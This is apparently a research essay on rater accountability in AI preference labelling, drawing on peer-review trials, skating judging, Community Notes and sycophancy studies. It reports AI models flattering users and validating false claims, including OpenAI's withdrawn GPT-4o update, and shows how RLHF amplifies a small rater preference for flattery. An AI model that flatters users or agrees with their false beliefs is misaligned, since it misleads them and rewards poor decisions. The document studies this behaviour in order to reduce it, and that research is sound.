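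People can reject AI advice more often without getting better at recognising bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, this left them right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always accepted the advice. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong. Tetlock and Mellers had warned that accountability can likewise change which errors people make without reducing them.

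### Critiques and suggested labels for raters

Whether a rater should resist an AI's suggestion depends on who tends to be right when they disagree. Suppose a rater is right on 70% of pairs, the AI on 85%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

P(AI right, given disagreement) = 0.85 × 0.30 / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 71%

A rater who rejects the AI's choice in 100 such disagreements, to look independent, therefore gives up 71 correct labels to gain 29.

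On pairs where the worse answer flatters the user, the rater could instead be right more often than the AI, because an AI system trained on ratings from people who liked flattery may also favour it. If the AI is right on only 30% of these pairs and the rater on 60%, the AI will be right in just 22% of their disagreements. A rater who went against the AI to look independent would then produce better labels, but only by luck. In the investment example, if the suggested label favours answer A, a rater who has worked out that only $75 is left should reject it because that calculation is as reliable as the students' gauges.

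There is little evidence from actual raters. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), people gave AI answers lower scores when they also saw AI-generated assistance that drew on additional documents. The lower scores alone don't show whether the assistance helped people notice faults or whether they just accepted its criticisms.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined people who checked AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. They tended slightly to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. People with less favourable attitudes towards AI were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer wrong labels uncorrected. This finding is a correlation, and more than half of the annotators skipped the survey that measured attitudes. Still, some scepticism seems useful when the job is to find mistakes and the evidence is on the screen.

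A requester could avoid the pressure in Almog's experiments by keeping raters' use of AI out of the reports that decide who gets more work, but a rater who accepts every suggestion may then go unnoticed. If a test has 20 gold pairs and a pass mark of 16, and the AI is right on 85% of such pairs, a rater who accepts every suggestion without reading passes 83% of the time. To catch this rater, the requester could attach wrong suggestions to half of the gold pairs, so that the rater gets only ten right. *Check the box!* recommends something similar for personnel software, with deliberate errors that the system points out when users miss them.

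The timing of the suggestion also matters. Almog's participants always chose before seeing it, so each switch left a record that they had changed their minds. If raters saw the suggestion first, nobody could tell how much they had relied on it, and they would have less reason to reject it just to look good. But the requester would lose their independent first choice, and an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) found that people adopt algorithmic advice considerably more often if they receive it before forming a view. The requester can instead have raters choose first and keep the record of switches for research, without showing it to anyone who decides on their pay.

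## Observed changes in rater anonymity in sport, peer review and online markets

Some organisations have changed who can see a rater's name while careers, publications or money depended on the ratings. Medical journals and a computer science conference tested such changes in randomised trials, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the change. Figure skating, an online labour market and Twitter changed the rules for everyone at once. Comparisons of ratings before and after those changes are weaker evidence because other things may have changed too.

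### Skating judges

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which mark. It hoped to disrupt deals between judges, since a judge who had promised a high mark could no longer prove they had given it. But the change made it harder for outsiders to notice when judges favoured skaters from their own country.

Figure skating judges had a reason to favour athletes from their own country, because national federations chose the judges. Those who showed this bias were more likely than others to judge at the Olympics. In ski jumping, where a central body chose the judges, biased judges were less likely to judge at the Olympics.

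The economist Eric Zitzewitz studied whether anonymity reduced this bias. Because people outside the union could no longer match marks to judges, he compared the scores skaters received with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. In results published in 2014, the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was slightly larger after the reform than before it. That advantage could come from the compatriot's own mark or from other judges who traded votes with the compatriot.

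Anonymity therefore did not solve the problem, and the loss of outside scrutiny may have made it worse. But the union also replaced its scoring system during those years, so the increase might have another cause. The union returned to named scores in 2016.

Zitzewitz inferred inaccuracy from bias, since a performance has no known correct score. The inference is reasonable because a judge's nationality shouldn't affect how well somebody skates, but this method can't detect mistakes that all judges share.

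A rater of AI outputs could face similar pressure if the vendor employing them hoped to win more work from the company behind one of the two chatbots. Hiding which company's chatbot wrote each answer would help, but hiding the rater's name from the public would not, because the vendor would still know it. A requester could also use Zitzewitz's method to check whether a chatbot wins more often when a particular vendor's staff rate it.

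### Reviewers who sign their reports

Scientific journals ask researchers to review each other's papers, and usually keep the reviewers' names from the authors. Reviewers who sign their reports may take more care, but they may also fear criticising an author who could later review their own work or influence their career.

van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, tested signing at the medical journal *BMJ*. They sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one of the two to be asked to let the authors know their name. Editors who did not know which reviewer this was then scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as whether the reviewer had discussed the paper's methods and supported their comments.

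The named reviewers' reports averaged 3.09 and the anonymous reviewers' reports 3.06. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a difference of 0.4 or more would matter to an editor, and their results make a difference that large very unlikely. The two groups also spent about the same time on their reviews.

These scores measure how thorough and constructive a review is, but not whether its criticisms are correct, as van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe an earlier trial that came closer to measuring accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper with deliberate errors. Reviewers who had to sign noticed an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they didn't know who had written the paper and 1.8 if they did. Anonymous reviewers noticed 2.1 and 1.9, respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance, so signing did not noticeably help reviewers find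 errors.

This is probably the most useful peer-review result for a requester who wants raters to catch false claims. The flawed paper worked like a gold question, and the reviewers were experts who could in principle have found the errors.

Later trials found small improvements in thoroughness and some signs of leniency. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a review, cites a trial by Walsh and colleagues at a psychiatry journal in which signed reviews were significantly better. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) went further than the 1999 trial. All their reviewers signed their reports to the authors, but the researchers told half of them that the public might also be able to read the reports.

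| Trial | Who would see the reviewer's name | Quality out of 5, with and without the change | Recommended rejection, with and without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1999 | The authors | 3.09 and 3.06 | 44% and 49% |
| Psychiatry journal, 2000 | The authors | 3.35 and 3.14 | 18% and 33% |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | The public as well as the authors | 3.40 and 3.36 | 38% and 43% |

The differences in rejection at the *BMJ* could be due to chance, but the difference at the psychiatry journal is too large for that. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomised trials and found that naming reviewers improved their reports by 0.14 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a random named review would be better than a random anonymous one 54% of the time. Naming reviewers also multiplied the odds that they recommended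 rejection by 0.56, so if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named ones would recommend rejecting about 36%.

None of the trials shows whether named or anonymous reviewers were better at rejecting the right papers. Named reviewers may have been too lenient, like the managers who inflate their staff's appraisals, or anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh.

A chatbot can't retaliate as an author can, but the 1999 trial suggests that users may be biased judges of raters. Authors scored the reviews of their own papers before they knew whether the journal would publish them. They gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection, while editors scored the two kinds almost equally. If users scored raters, a rater who chose answer B in the investment example might get a poor score because that answer corrects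 the user's arithmetic.

### Who refuses to be named

In the 1999 trial, 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. At these rates, an editor would have to invite 154 people instead of 130 to get 100 reviewers. But the true gap could be from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 who declined in the named group said their main reason was opposition to open review. Godlee, who argues for open review, accepts that it probably makes more reviewers decline.

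In the 2010 trial, reviewers who were told that their reports might go online spent 25 minutes longer on them, but the reports were no better on average. Of the 1,039 people approached, 55% declined to take part. Publicity may have put some of them off, but the trial can't show this, because everyone received the same invitation and the researchers had no ordinary refusal rate for comparison. Reviewers learned whether their own report might go online only after they had agreed to take part. By then, those who minded publicity most had probably already refused, so the trial may underestimate how much publicity changes reviews.

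The effect of refusals depends on who refuses. At the psychiatry journal, reviewers who declined to join the trial wrote reviews that scored 2.78 on average, lower than those of reviewers who joined. Losing them might have raised the average quality. But an AI company that wanted to publish its raters' names could lose a different group, such as doctors who worry that a patient or employer will read their verdict on a disputed treatment. Crowd workers who depend on the income might stay but choose safer answers. Comparing named and anonymous raters only after the refusals would mix up the effect of naming people with the effect of losing some of them.

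### Hiding reviewers from one another

Reviewers may also defer to each other. At many computer science conferences, a paper's reviewers submit separate scores and then discuss the paper online. For *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly divided the papers and reviewers of UAI 2022, an artificial intelligence conference, into two groups. A paper's reviewers could see each other's names in one group but not in the other. In both groups, the meta-reviewer overseeing each paper knew the reviewers' names, but the paper's authors did not.

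Rastogi and colleagues then looked at papers that had both senior reviewers, such as professors, and junior ones, such as graduate students. They checked whose original score was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one. Each group had 242 such papers.

| Whose score was closest to the decision | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
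| Only senior reviewers | 40% | 50% |
| Only junior reviewers | 29% | 25% |
| Both, in a tie | 31% | 25% |

Senior reviewers apparently had more influence when others could see who they were. The difference is only just statistically significant, and part of it may arise because senior reviewers made up 63% of assignments in the group with visible names and 60% in the other, which gave them slightly more chances to be closest.

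Junior reviewers posted about as often whether or not their names were hidden. Senior reviewers posted more under anonymity, with 0.49 messages per paper compared with 0.40. Perhaps junior reviewers already said what they thought, and others took their arguments more seriously when nobody knew who was making them.

Reviewers' messages were about equally polite whether their names were hidden or visible, and the conference accepted 36% of papers whose reviewers were anonymous and 37% of the others. In a survey that only 23% of reviewers answered, those whose names had been hidden did not report feeling more comfortable expressing their opinions. Respondents still slightly preferred anonymity, and on average they rated feeling safe to speak as the most important consideration. Of the 167 who answered a question about dishonesty, 12 said they had experienced dishonest behaviour that they linked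 to visible names, such as authors pressing reviewers for a favourable verdict.

The trial measured influence and had no known correct decisions against which to check accuracy. If professors judge papers better than students do, deferring to them could have improved the decisions.

AI raters usually work alone, with no senior colleague to impress. The result matters more when a vendor asks a group that includes a team leader to agree on a difficult comparison between two answers. The vendor could hide who made each argument, but a well-known person may still reveal their identity. Some of the survey's respondents reported that famous researchers had done this in anonymous discussions to sway the outcome.

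Requesters might also do better to skip discussion among raters. Rastogi and colleagues cite three controlled studies of grant applications in which panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had before it.

### Public praise and private doubts

Online marketplaces rely on buyers to warn each other about bad sellers. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five marketplaces. In a 2017 version of the research, Filippas and colleagues estimated that at least 35% to 45% of the increase in one online labour market came from raters lowering their standards, though sellers may also have improved.

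The best evidence comes from private feedback on the same work. According to a summary by the education site tutor2u, the platform asked employers for a second rating and promised that neither the worker nor other employers would see it. Public ratings rose but private ones did not, although better work should have raised both. When the platform later began publishing the second type of rating, those ratings began to rise too.

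This study was not a randomised trial, but it is more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after comparison because it has two ratings of the same job. It lacks an independent measure of work quality. Employers were probably more candid in private, though a private rating can also be unfair.

Ratings can keep rising even if nobody becomes more satisfied. If the average rating is 4 stars, an employer can give 4 stars for decent work without harming the worker. If other employers become more generous and the average rises to 4.7, the same 4 stars look like a warning, and the worker may lose a job as a result. The employer therefore gives 5 stars, which raises the average further. Eventually the ratings contain little information. According to tutor2u, the economists cite a finding that nearly 90% of trips on Uber's standard service in Chicago in early 2017 received a perfect rating.

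Sellers may be able to retaliate with a complaint or a bad rating of their own. But Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to raters' wish not to harm the seller, which could persist even if the seller never learned who gave the rating. Private feedback removed this worry too, because a low rating could no longer deter the next employer.

Raters have less reason to be lenient with a chatbot than with a worker whose next job may depend on the rating. Leniency toward all answers doesn't affect preference labels, which only record which answer is better. But if a requester asks for a separate score for each answer, increasingly generous raters could eventually give both the good answer and the bad one full marks.

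The pressure is much more likely to affect people who check other raters' work. A reviewer may let a doubtful label pass, knowing that a colleague may lose income if it is marked down. The requester could ask for an honest opinion and promise not to use it in decisions about the colleague's pay. The marketplace evidence suggests that this promise would make reviewers more candid, but the requester would then need another way to identify careless raters.

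### An alias with a track record

Twitter, now called X, launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in January 2021. Volunteers add notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Contributors first appeared under their usual Twitter usernames, but in November 2021 Twitter gave each of them an alias to protect them while still keeping a record of their work.

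The designers of Community Notes had expected real names to build trust and let experts rely on their credentials. But in *The Making of Community Notes* (2024), an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, the product designer Lucas Neumann recalls that contributors did not want their names on certain notes, such as one on a post by the president. The team also came to think that a note should persuade readers by its content and sources, regardless of who wrote it. Popular Science's *Twitter's fledgling misinformation tool is adding aliases* (2021) reports that most active and prospective participants preferred an alias, especially women and Black people.

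Any retaliation here was likely to come from powerful people, their followers or the contributor's own friends. Twitter's *Aliases*, a guide for contributors, suggests that people using an alias may feel freer to criticise their own political side. It also says that aliases should not reduce accountability, so every alias has a public profile that lists past notes and shows how helpful others have found the person's contributions. Contributors whose notes others find unhelpful can lose the right to write more.

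A track record holds people accountable only if they can't easily abandon a bad one. Contributors to Twitter's pilot could choose from five random aliases but could not change their choice later. To join, they also needed a phone number that Twitter could verify, which made it harder to start again with a new account. Paid raters face a similar obstacle if their platform links each worker ID to a bank account.

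The record also helps Twitter decide which notes to show. A note that simply gets many votes may just appeal to one political side, so the algorithm looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. With a single scale for political viewpoint, the formula is

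predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Suppose the average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A partisan note has a viewpoint of 0.4 and a helpfulness of 0.10. Its predicted rating is 0.8 from raters on its own side and 0 from those on the other side. A neutral note has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.35, so its predicted rating is 0.65 from everyone. If nine out of ten raters are on the partisan note's side, that note has the higher average predicted rating, 0.72. The algorithm still ranks the neutral note higher because its helpfulness is higher.

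This calculation requires many ratings from the same person, but not the person's name. Anonymous votes that can't be linked to the same rater would not be enough, because nobody could tell a lenient rater from a strict one or work out a rater's viewpoint. A developer could use the same method on preference labels to separate an answer's quality from a particular rater's liking for a warm tone, but it would not remove a taste for flattery that nearly all raters share.

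Evidence that the aliases themselves improved accuracy is much weaker. Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes their algorithm selected helped readers understand misleading posts, and Baxter and colleagues cite a medical study that judged a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be highly accurate. Both results cover only notes that the system had selected, and neither compares notes written under usernames with notes written under aliases.

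The number of contributions in the pilot doesn't show what effect aliases had either. Wojcik and colleagues counted 15,368 notes and about 160,000 ratings after 45 weeks, but Twitter introduced aliases only around week 43. Thousands of people had therefore been willing to take part under their usernames, although others may have stayed away or avoided the most dangerous topics. X publishes the data, so researchers could compare notes from before and after the change, but any difference might also be due to Twitter's new algorithm or the many people it admitted as the project grew.

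Twitter's experience does suggest that people can want an alias and still care about their record. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds evidence that having a note published encourages its author to continue. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced its own version, it also left authors' names off notes. Meta says in *Community Notes* that it may later add profiles with a record of past contributions.

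An alias doesn't remove all social pressure. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay that reviews research on the subject, reports that anonymous people can conform more closely to their group's norms. Contributors whose standing depends on other people's ratings have an extra reason to conform, as do raters paid for agreeing with each other. The essay also disputes the assumption that real names make people truthful, because people may share false claims to show loyalty to their side when political hostility is strong.

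Raters of AI outputs seldom face the public attention that worried Twitter's contributors, but some could. If a developer published raters' labels on whether a chatbot should criticise a politician, aliases would protect the raters from that politician's supporters, but the developer could still drop their accounts.

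## Sycophancy in recorded human feedback

Researchers have searched several records of ordinary rating work for signs that people reward flattery. The records show how often people choose the agreeable answer and give some clues about why. The reasons matter because accountability could remove only some of them. However, the records don't compare accountable raters with unaccountable ones.

### How much agreement counts

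Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness labels that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which was closer to what the user believed. They then estimated how much each feature counted:

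P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1f1 + w2f2 + … + w23f23)))

Here f is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal, and w is the feature's weight. This is the reward-model formula, with the difference between the two scores calculated from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

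Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that most improved an answer's chance of winning, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. An answer that agreed with the user would therefore win at most about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so a false answer that agreed with the user gained from agreeing but lost from being false.

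A preference for answers that agree with the user isn't always a mistake, because users are often right. It could also be partly a preference for truth. If GPT-4 misjudged which answer was more truthful, and answers that agreed with the user were true more often than not, the formula would count some of the effect of truth as an effect of agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted agreement from flattery. Their AI grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flagged answers for inappropriate agreement if they failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and for inappropriate pushback if they challenged a valid one.

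They applied this to three sets of labels. The first, the dataset Sharma and colleagues had studied, came from paid crowd workers acting as users. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from two chatbots. The third, Community Alignment, came from annotators in five countries who chose among four answers.

| Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Preferred the only answer that wrongly agreed | Preferred the only answer that wrongly objected |
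|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment annotators | 15.8% | 14.3% | 50% | 39% |

The last two columns are calculated from the shares Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, and cover only pairs in which only one answer had the fault.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for flattery is weak. Even among the paid workers, the share of all pairs in which only the preferred answer wrongly agreed was just 2.3 percentage points higher than the share in which only the rejected answer did. But in most pairs, both answers wrongly agreed or neither did, and a reward model learns little about flattery from those pairs. In the remaining pairs, the paid workers chose the wrongly agreeable answer 58% of the time, close to the 60 in 100 of the investment example. Some of these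 choices were probably reasonable, since the agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

People also tended to reject answers that disagreed with the user when the user was right. That preference is sensible, but a reward model trained on it could learn to penalize disagreement in general.

These percentages depend on an AI grader, which matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. Two other AI graders agreed with it only moderately on the preference data, and the share of answers flagged for inappropriate agreement ranged from 31% to 42%. In every dataset, people on balance preferred the more agreeable answer, whichever of the three graders was used.

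### Paid raters, users and anonymous voters

Chatbot Arena's visitors were the most anonymous of the three groups, but overall they favoured agreeable answers slightly less than the paid workers did. On false claims about morality or other people, they favoured agreeable answers much more than the paid workers did. The more agreeable answer to these claims won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points among the paid workers, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

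Personal involvement may explain this better than anonymity. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a sister and then votes on the replies has more of a stake in hearing that the sister is to blame than a paid worker with an invented problem. Visitors who made a false claim but seemed open to criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points, so what they hoped to hear seems to have mattered. But the datasets also differed in their questions, answers and instructions, any of which could explain the gaps.

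Anonymous votes are also vulnerable to manipulation, a separate problem from flattery. Researchers have studied how this could happen on public leaderboards, where a voter may want a particular chatbot to win. Suppose two equally good chatbots have each won 500 of 1,000 votes against each other, and someone who recognises one by its style adds 100 votes for it. That chatbot now leads by 600 to 500, giving it a score advantage of 0.18, or about 32 Elo points. Tying votes to a lasting alias would help the website notice a voter who always picks the same chatbot, without revealing anyone's name.

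When users rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions in its app, the company can usually link the rating to an account, so they aren't anonymous to it. But nobody asks them for reasons, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

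Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers were staff who knew the company's written rules for its models well, and their colleagues knew who they were. That doesn't prove that accountability made them better judges, because they also had more experience than the users and were looking for different things.

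In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help with the investment example, because a user who gives answer A a thumbs-up today may think differently after checking their account balance.

But some users never find out that a chatbot has misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI classifiers to find those in which the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, most often through sycophantic validation and much less often through invented facts. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations flagged for such risks more often than to conversations in general. Most users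 who had apparently acted on a false belief still held it, so they would have given another favourable rating if asked again later.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A 60–40 preference for flattery among raters doesn't produce a chatbot that flatters 60% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when training pushes a chatbot towards answers with high reward scores while limiting how far it can move from its original behaviour. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers to a prompt have one score and all correcting answers another, their result comes down to

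odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the score of an agreeing answer minus that of a correcting one, and β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. In the investment example, 60 of 100 raters chose the flattering answer, which gives a gap of 0.41. If the untrained chatbot agrees with such users 30% of the time, training raises this to 39% when β is 1, 59% when β is 3, and 76% when β is 5.

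If 60 of the 100 raters had chosen the correction instead, the gap would be −0.41, and the same training with β at 3 would lower the rate from 30% to 11%. Changing 20 of the 100 labels therefore determines whether training makes the chatbot much more or much less sycophantic. The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with a false claim before training. If it did so 1% of the time, training with the harmful labels and β at 3 would raise the rate to only about 3%.

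Raters differ more on some pairs than on others, and Shapira and colleagues show how to combine them. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, take the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average:

bias = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

If the reward model can match the raters' preferences exactly, it favours agreement on average whenever this number is positive. It can therefore favour correction even when the agreeing answer wins most pairs. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs, but only 5% of the time on a tenth pair where the error is blatant, the number is −0.11. By this argument, ensuring that raters catch every blatant error could help a lot, although in Wu's tests with flipped labels, errors on close pairs did the most damage.

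Shapira and colleagues then tested existing reward models. They took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers also had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

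Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2, but using Claude 2's reward model to select the best of several answers reduced two of the three kinds they measured. Sycophancy was already present before this stage of training, so labels can't be the only source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source that doesn't involve labels. Putting a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models.

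### Why people choose the flattering answer

A rater may choose a false but flattering answer because they can't tell it is false, because they could tell but don't check, or because they prefer it even though they know it is false. The preference label is the same in all three cases.

Sharma and colleagues tested raters who had little chance of finding out whether a reply was true. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and had a model write two replies to a user who stated each one. The first reply corrected the user and explained why, while the second defended the misconception. To make the second reply persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers compared each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and may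 not have held them, and their instructions told them not to look anything up.

The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 chose the false reply in 45% of the hardest cases, and 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare "I don't think that's right". The 95% figure may largely reflect a preference for answers that give reasons. Some of the workers' apparent mistakes may have been correct choices, since the researchers concede that a few of the misconceptions could be true.

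Accountability could hardly have helped these workers, who were not free to look up the facts they lacked.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied raters who probably could have found more errors. Crowd workers marked whether AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides contained particular faults, including factual errors. Other workers scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Factual errors, which take more effort to notice than refusals to answer, lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did.

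The researchers then had models write some texts in an authoritative tone and others in a cautious one, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in the authoritative texts. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone, but the workers thought they contained more. Across all the texts, assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. Better texts might also strike people as more assertive, so this correlation may not be entirely due to bias.

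An assertive tone is distinct from sycophancy, but a flattering answer can also be assertive. If answer A tells the investor without hesitation that the gain cancelled the loss, while answer B says it might be worth doing the sum again, A has the advantage of both agreeing with the investor and sounding certain, whether or not its arithmetic is right.

The workers weren't clicking at random, and all of them had perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs. In the first of the two experiments, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different question, and the workers scored these lower than the alternative over 97% of the time. People can therefore pass an attention check and have a perfect approval rating without checking facts. To reduce sycophancy, a requester has to test for that specific mistake, for example by including gold pairs in which one answer is warm but false.

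Clear evidence that people knowingly choose false answers is harder to find. The Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims are consistent with such behaviour, but those voters may also have believed what they wrote. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour the agreeing answer because it matches their own opinion. They expect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which is the arrangement Schulman asked about.

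Some raters may also understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who reads it as supportive can choose answer A in good faith, and will choose it again if shown the same pair later.

Other raters have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people whose ratings were inconsistent. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Random noise alone would probably have changed the majority mainly where opinion was already close.

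There was no answer key, so the new majorities may be no more accurate than the old ones. Harm ratings also don't measure sycophancy. Still, the finding suggests that a modest number of careless or undecided raters can determine many labels. Accountability might make these raters pay attention, but it might also lead them to make up an opinion they can defend.

### What accountability could remove from 100 labels

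How much accountability can help depends on how common each of these causes is. Suppose 100 raters each label the investment pair once, and 60 choose the flattering answer A. Suppose also that accountability affects only people who don't check, and that everyone who does check gets the sum right and chooses B.

| Why the 60 raters chose A | Wrong labels if half of those who don't check start to | Wrong labels if all of them do |
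|---|---|---|
| 12 can't tell, 36 don't check, 12 like A anyway | 42 | 24 |
| 20 can't tell, 20 don't check, 20 like A anyway | 50 | 40 |
| 36 can't tell, 12 don't check, 12 like A anyway | 54 | 48 |
| 12 can't tell, 12 don't check, 36 like A anyway | 54 | 48 |

In the first row, perfect accountability removes 36 of the 60 wrong labels, and the reward model scores B 1.15 higher than A. In the last two rows, it removes only 12, and B scores 0.08 higher. With β at 3, a chatbot that agreed with such users 30% of the time before training would still agree 25% of the time afterward. If only half of the non-checkers in those rows start checking when held accountable, A still scores higher than B, and training makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

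The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real proportions, which surely vary between tasks. Most adults can work out what happens to $100 that falls by half and then rises by half, so the main problem there is probably that raters don't check. Most crowd workers couldn't judge an answer about drug interactions however hard they tried, so a requester would do better to hire pharmacists. A requester could learn something about the proportions by asking raters separately which answer is true and which they prefer. This would identify people who know that A is false but prefer it, unless they were too embarrassed to admit it.

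### Answering to the user or to a fact-checker

Accountability may also change what raters choose after they have checked, depending on whom they answer to. In the second row of the table, each cause accounts for 20 wrong labels. If any audience makes the 20 careless raters do the sum, 60 raters then have the right answer and are willing to choose it.

If raters must justify their choices to a fact-checker, some of those who like A anyway may switch to B because they don't want to defend bad arithmetic. If half of them switch, 30 wrong labels remain. If the user will see and score the rater's choice, some raters may choose A because they don't want to disappoint somebody who has just lost money. If a third of the 60 raters who would otherwise choose B do this, the number of wrong labels returns to 60, and the raters' extra care has not improved the labels. If half do, there are 70 wrong labels,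 which is worse than with no accountability.

No experiment has compared these two audiences for raters of AI outputs. But people shift their stated opinions towards an audience whose views they know. Users who score raters might also favour agreement, as authors did in the 1999 *BMJ* trial.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an AI system in place of the human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. None of the instructions mentioned sycophancy, but the ones for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". An AI judge then used each set of instructions to train a small language model.

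After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to please a judge who favored these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite instructions. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

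The experiment shows that a requester can unintentionally reward flattery just by describing a pleasant quality. It can't tell us how far human raters would conform, because an AI judge follows its instructions more literally than a person would.

Making raters answer to a fact-checker could cause the opposite mistake. Raters who fear missing an error might start to favour any answer that corrects the user, even when the user is right. A chatbot trained on those ratings would then learn to dispute true claims. To prevent this, the fact-checker should also review pairs in which the user is correct and the agreeable answer is better.

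## What paid raters report about their work

Most paid raters are already accountable to someone, but seldom to a fact-checker who has time to discuss a label. They describe being timed, given quality scores and checked by reviewers they never meet, and many fear losing access to work without learning why.

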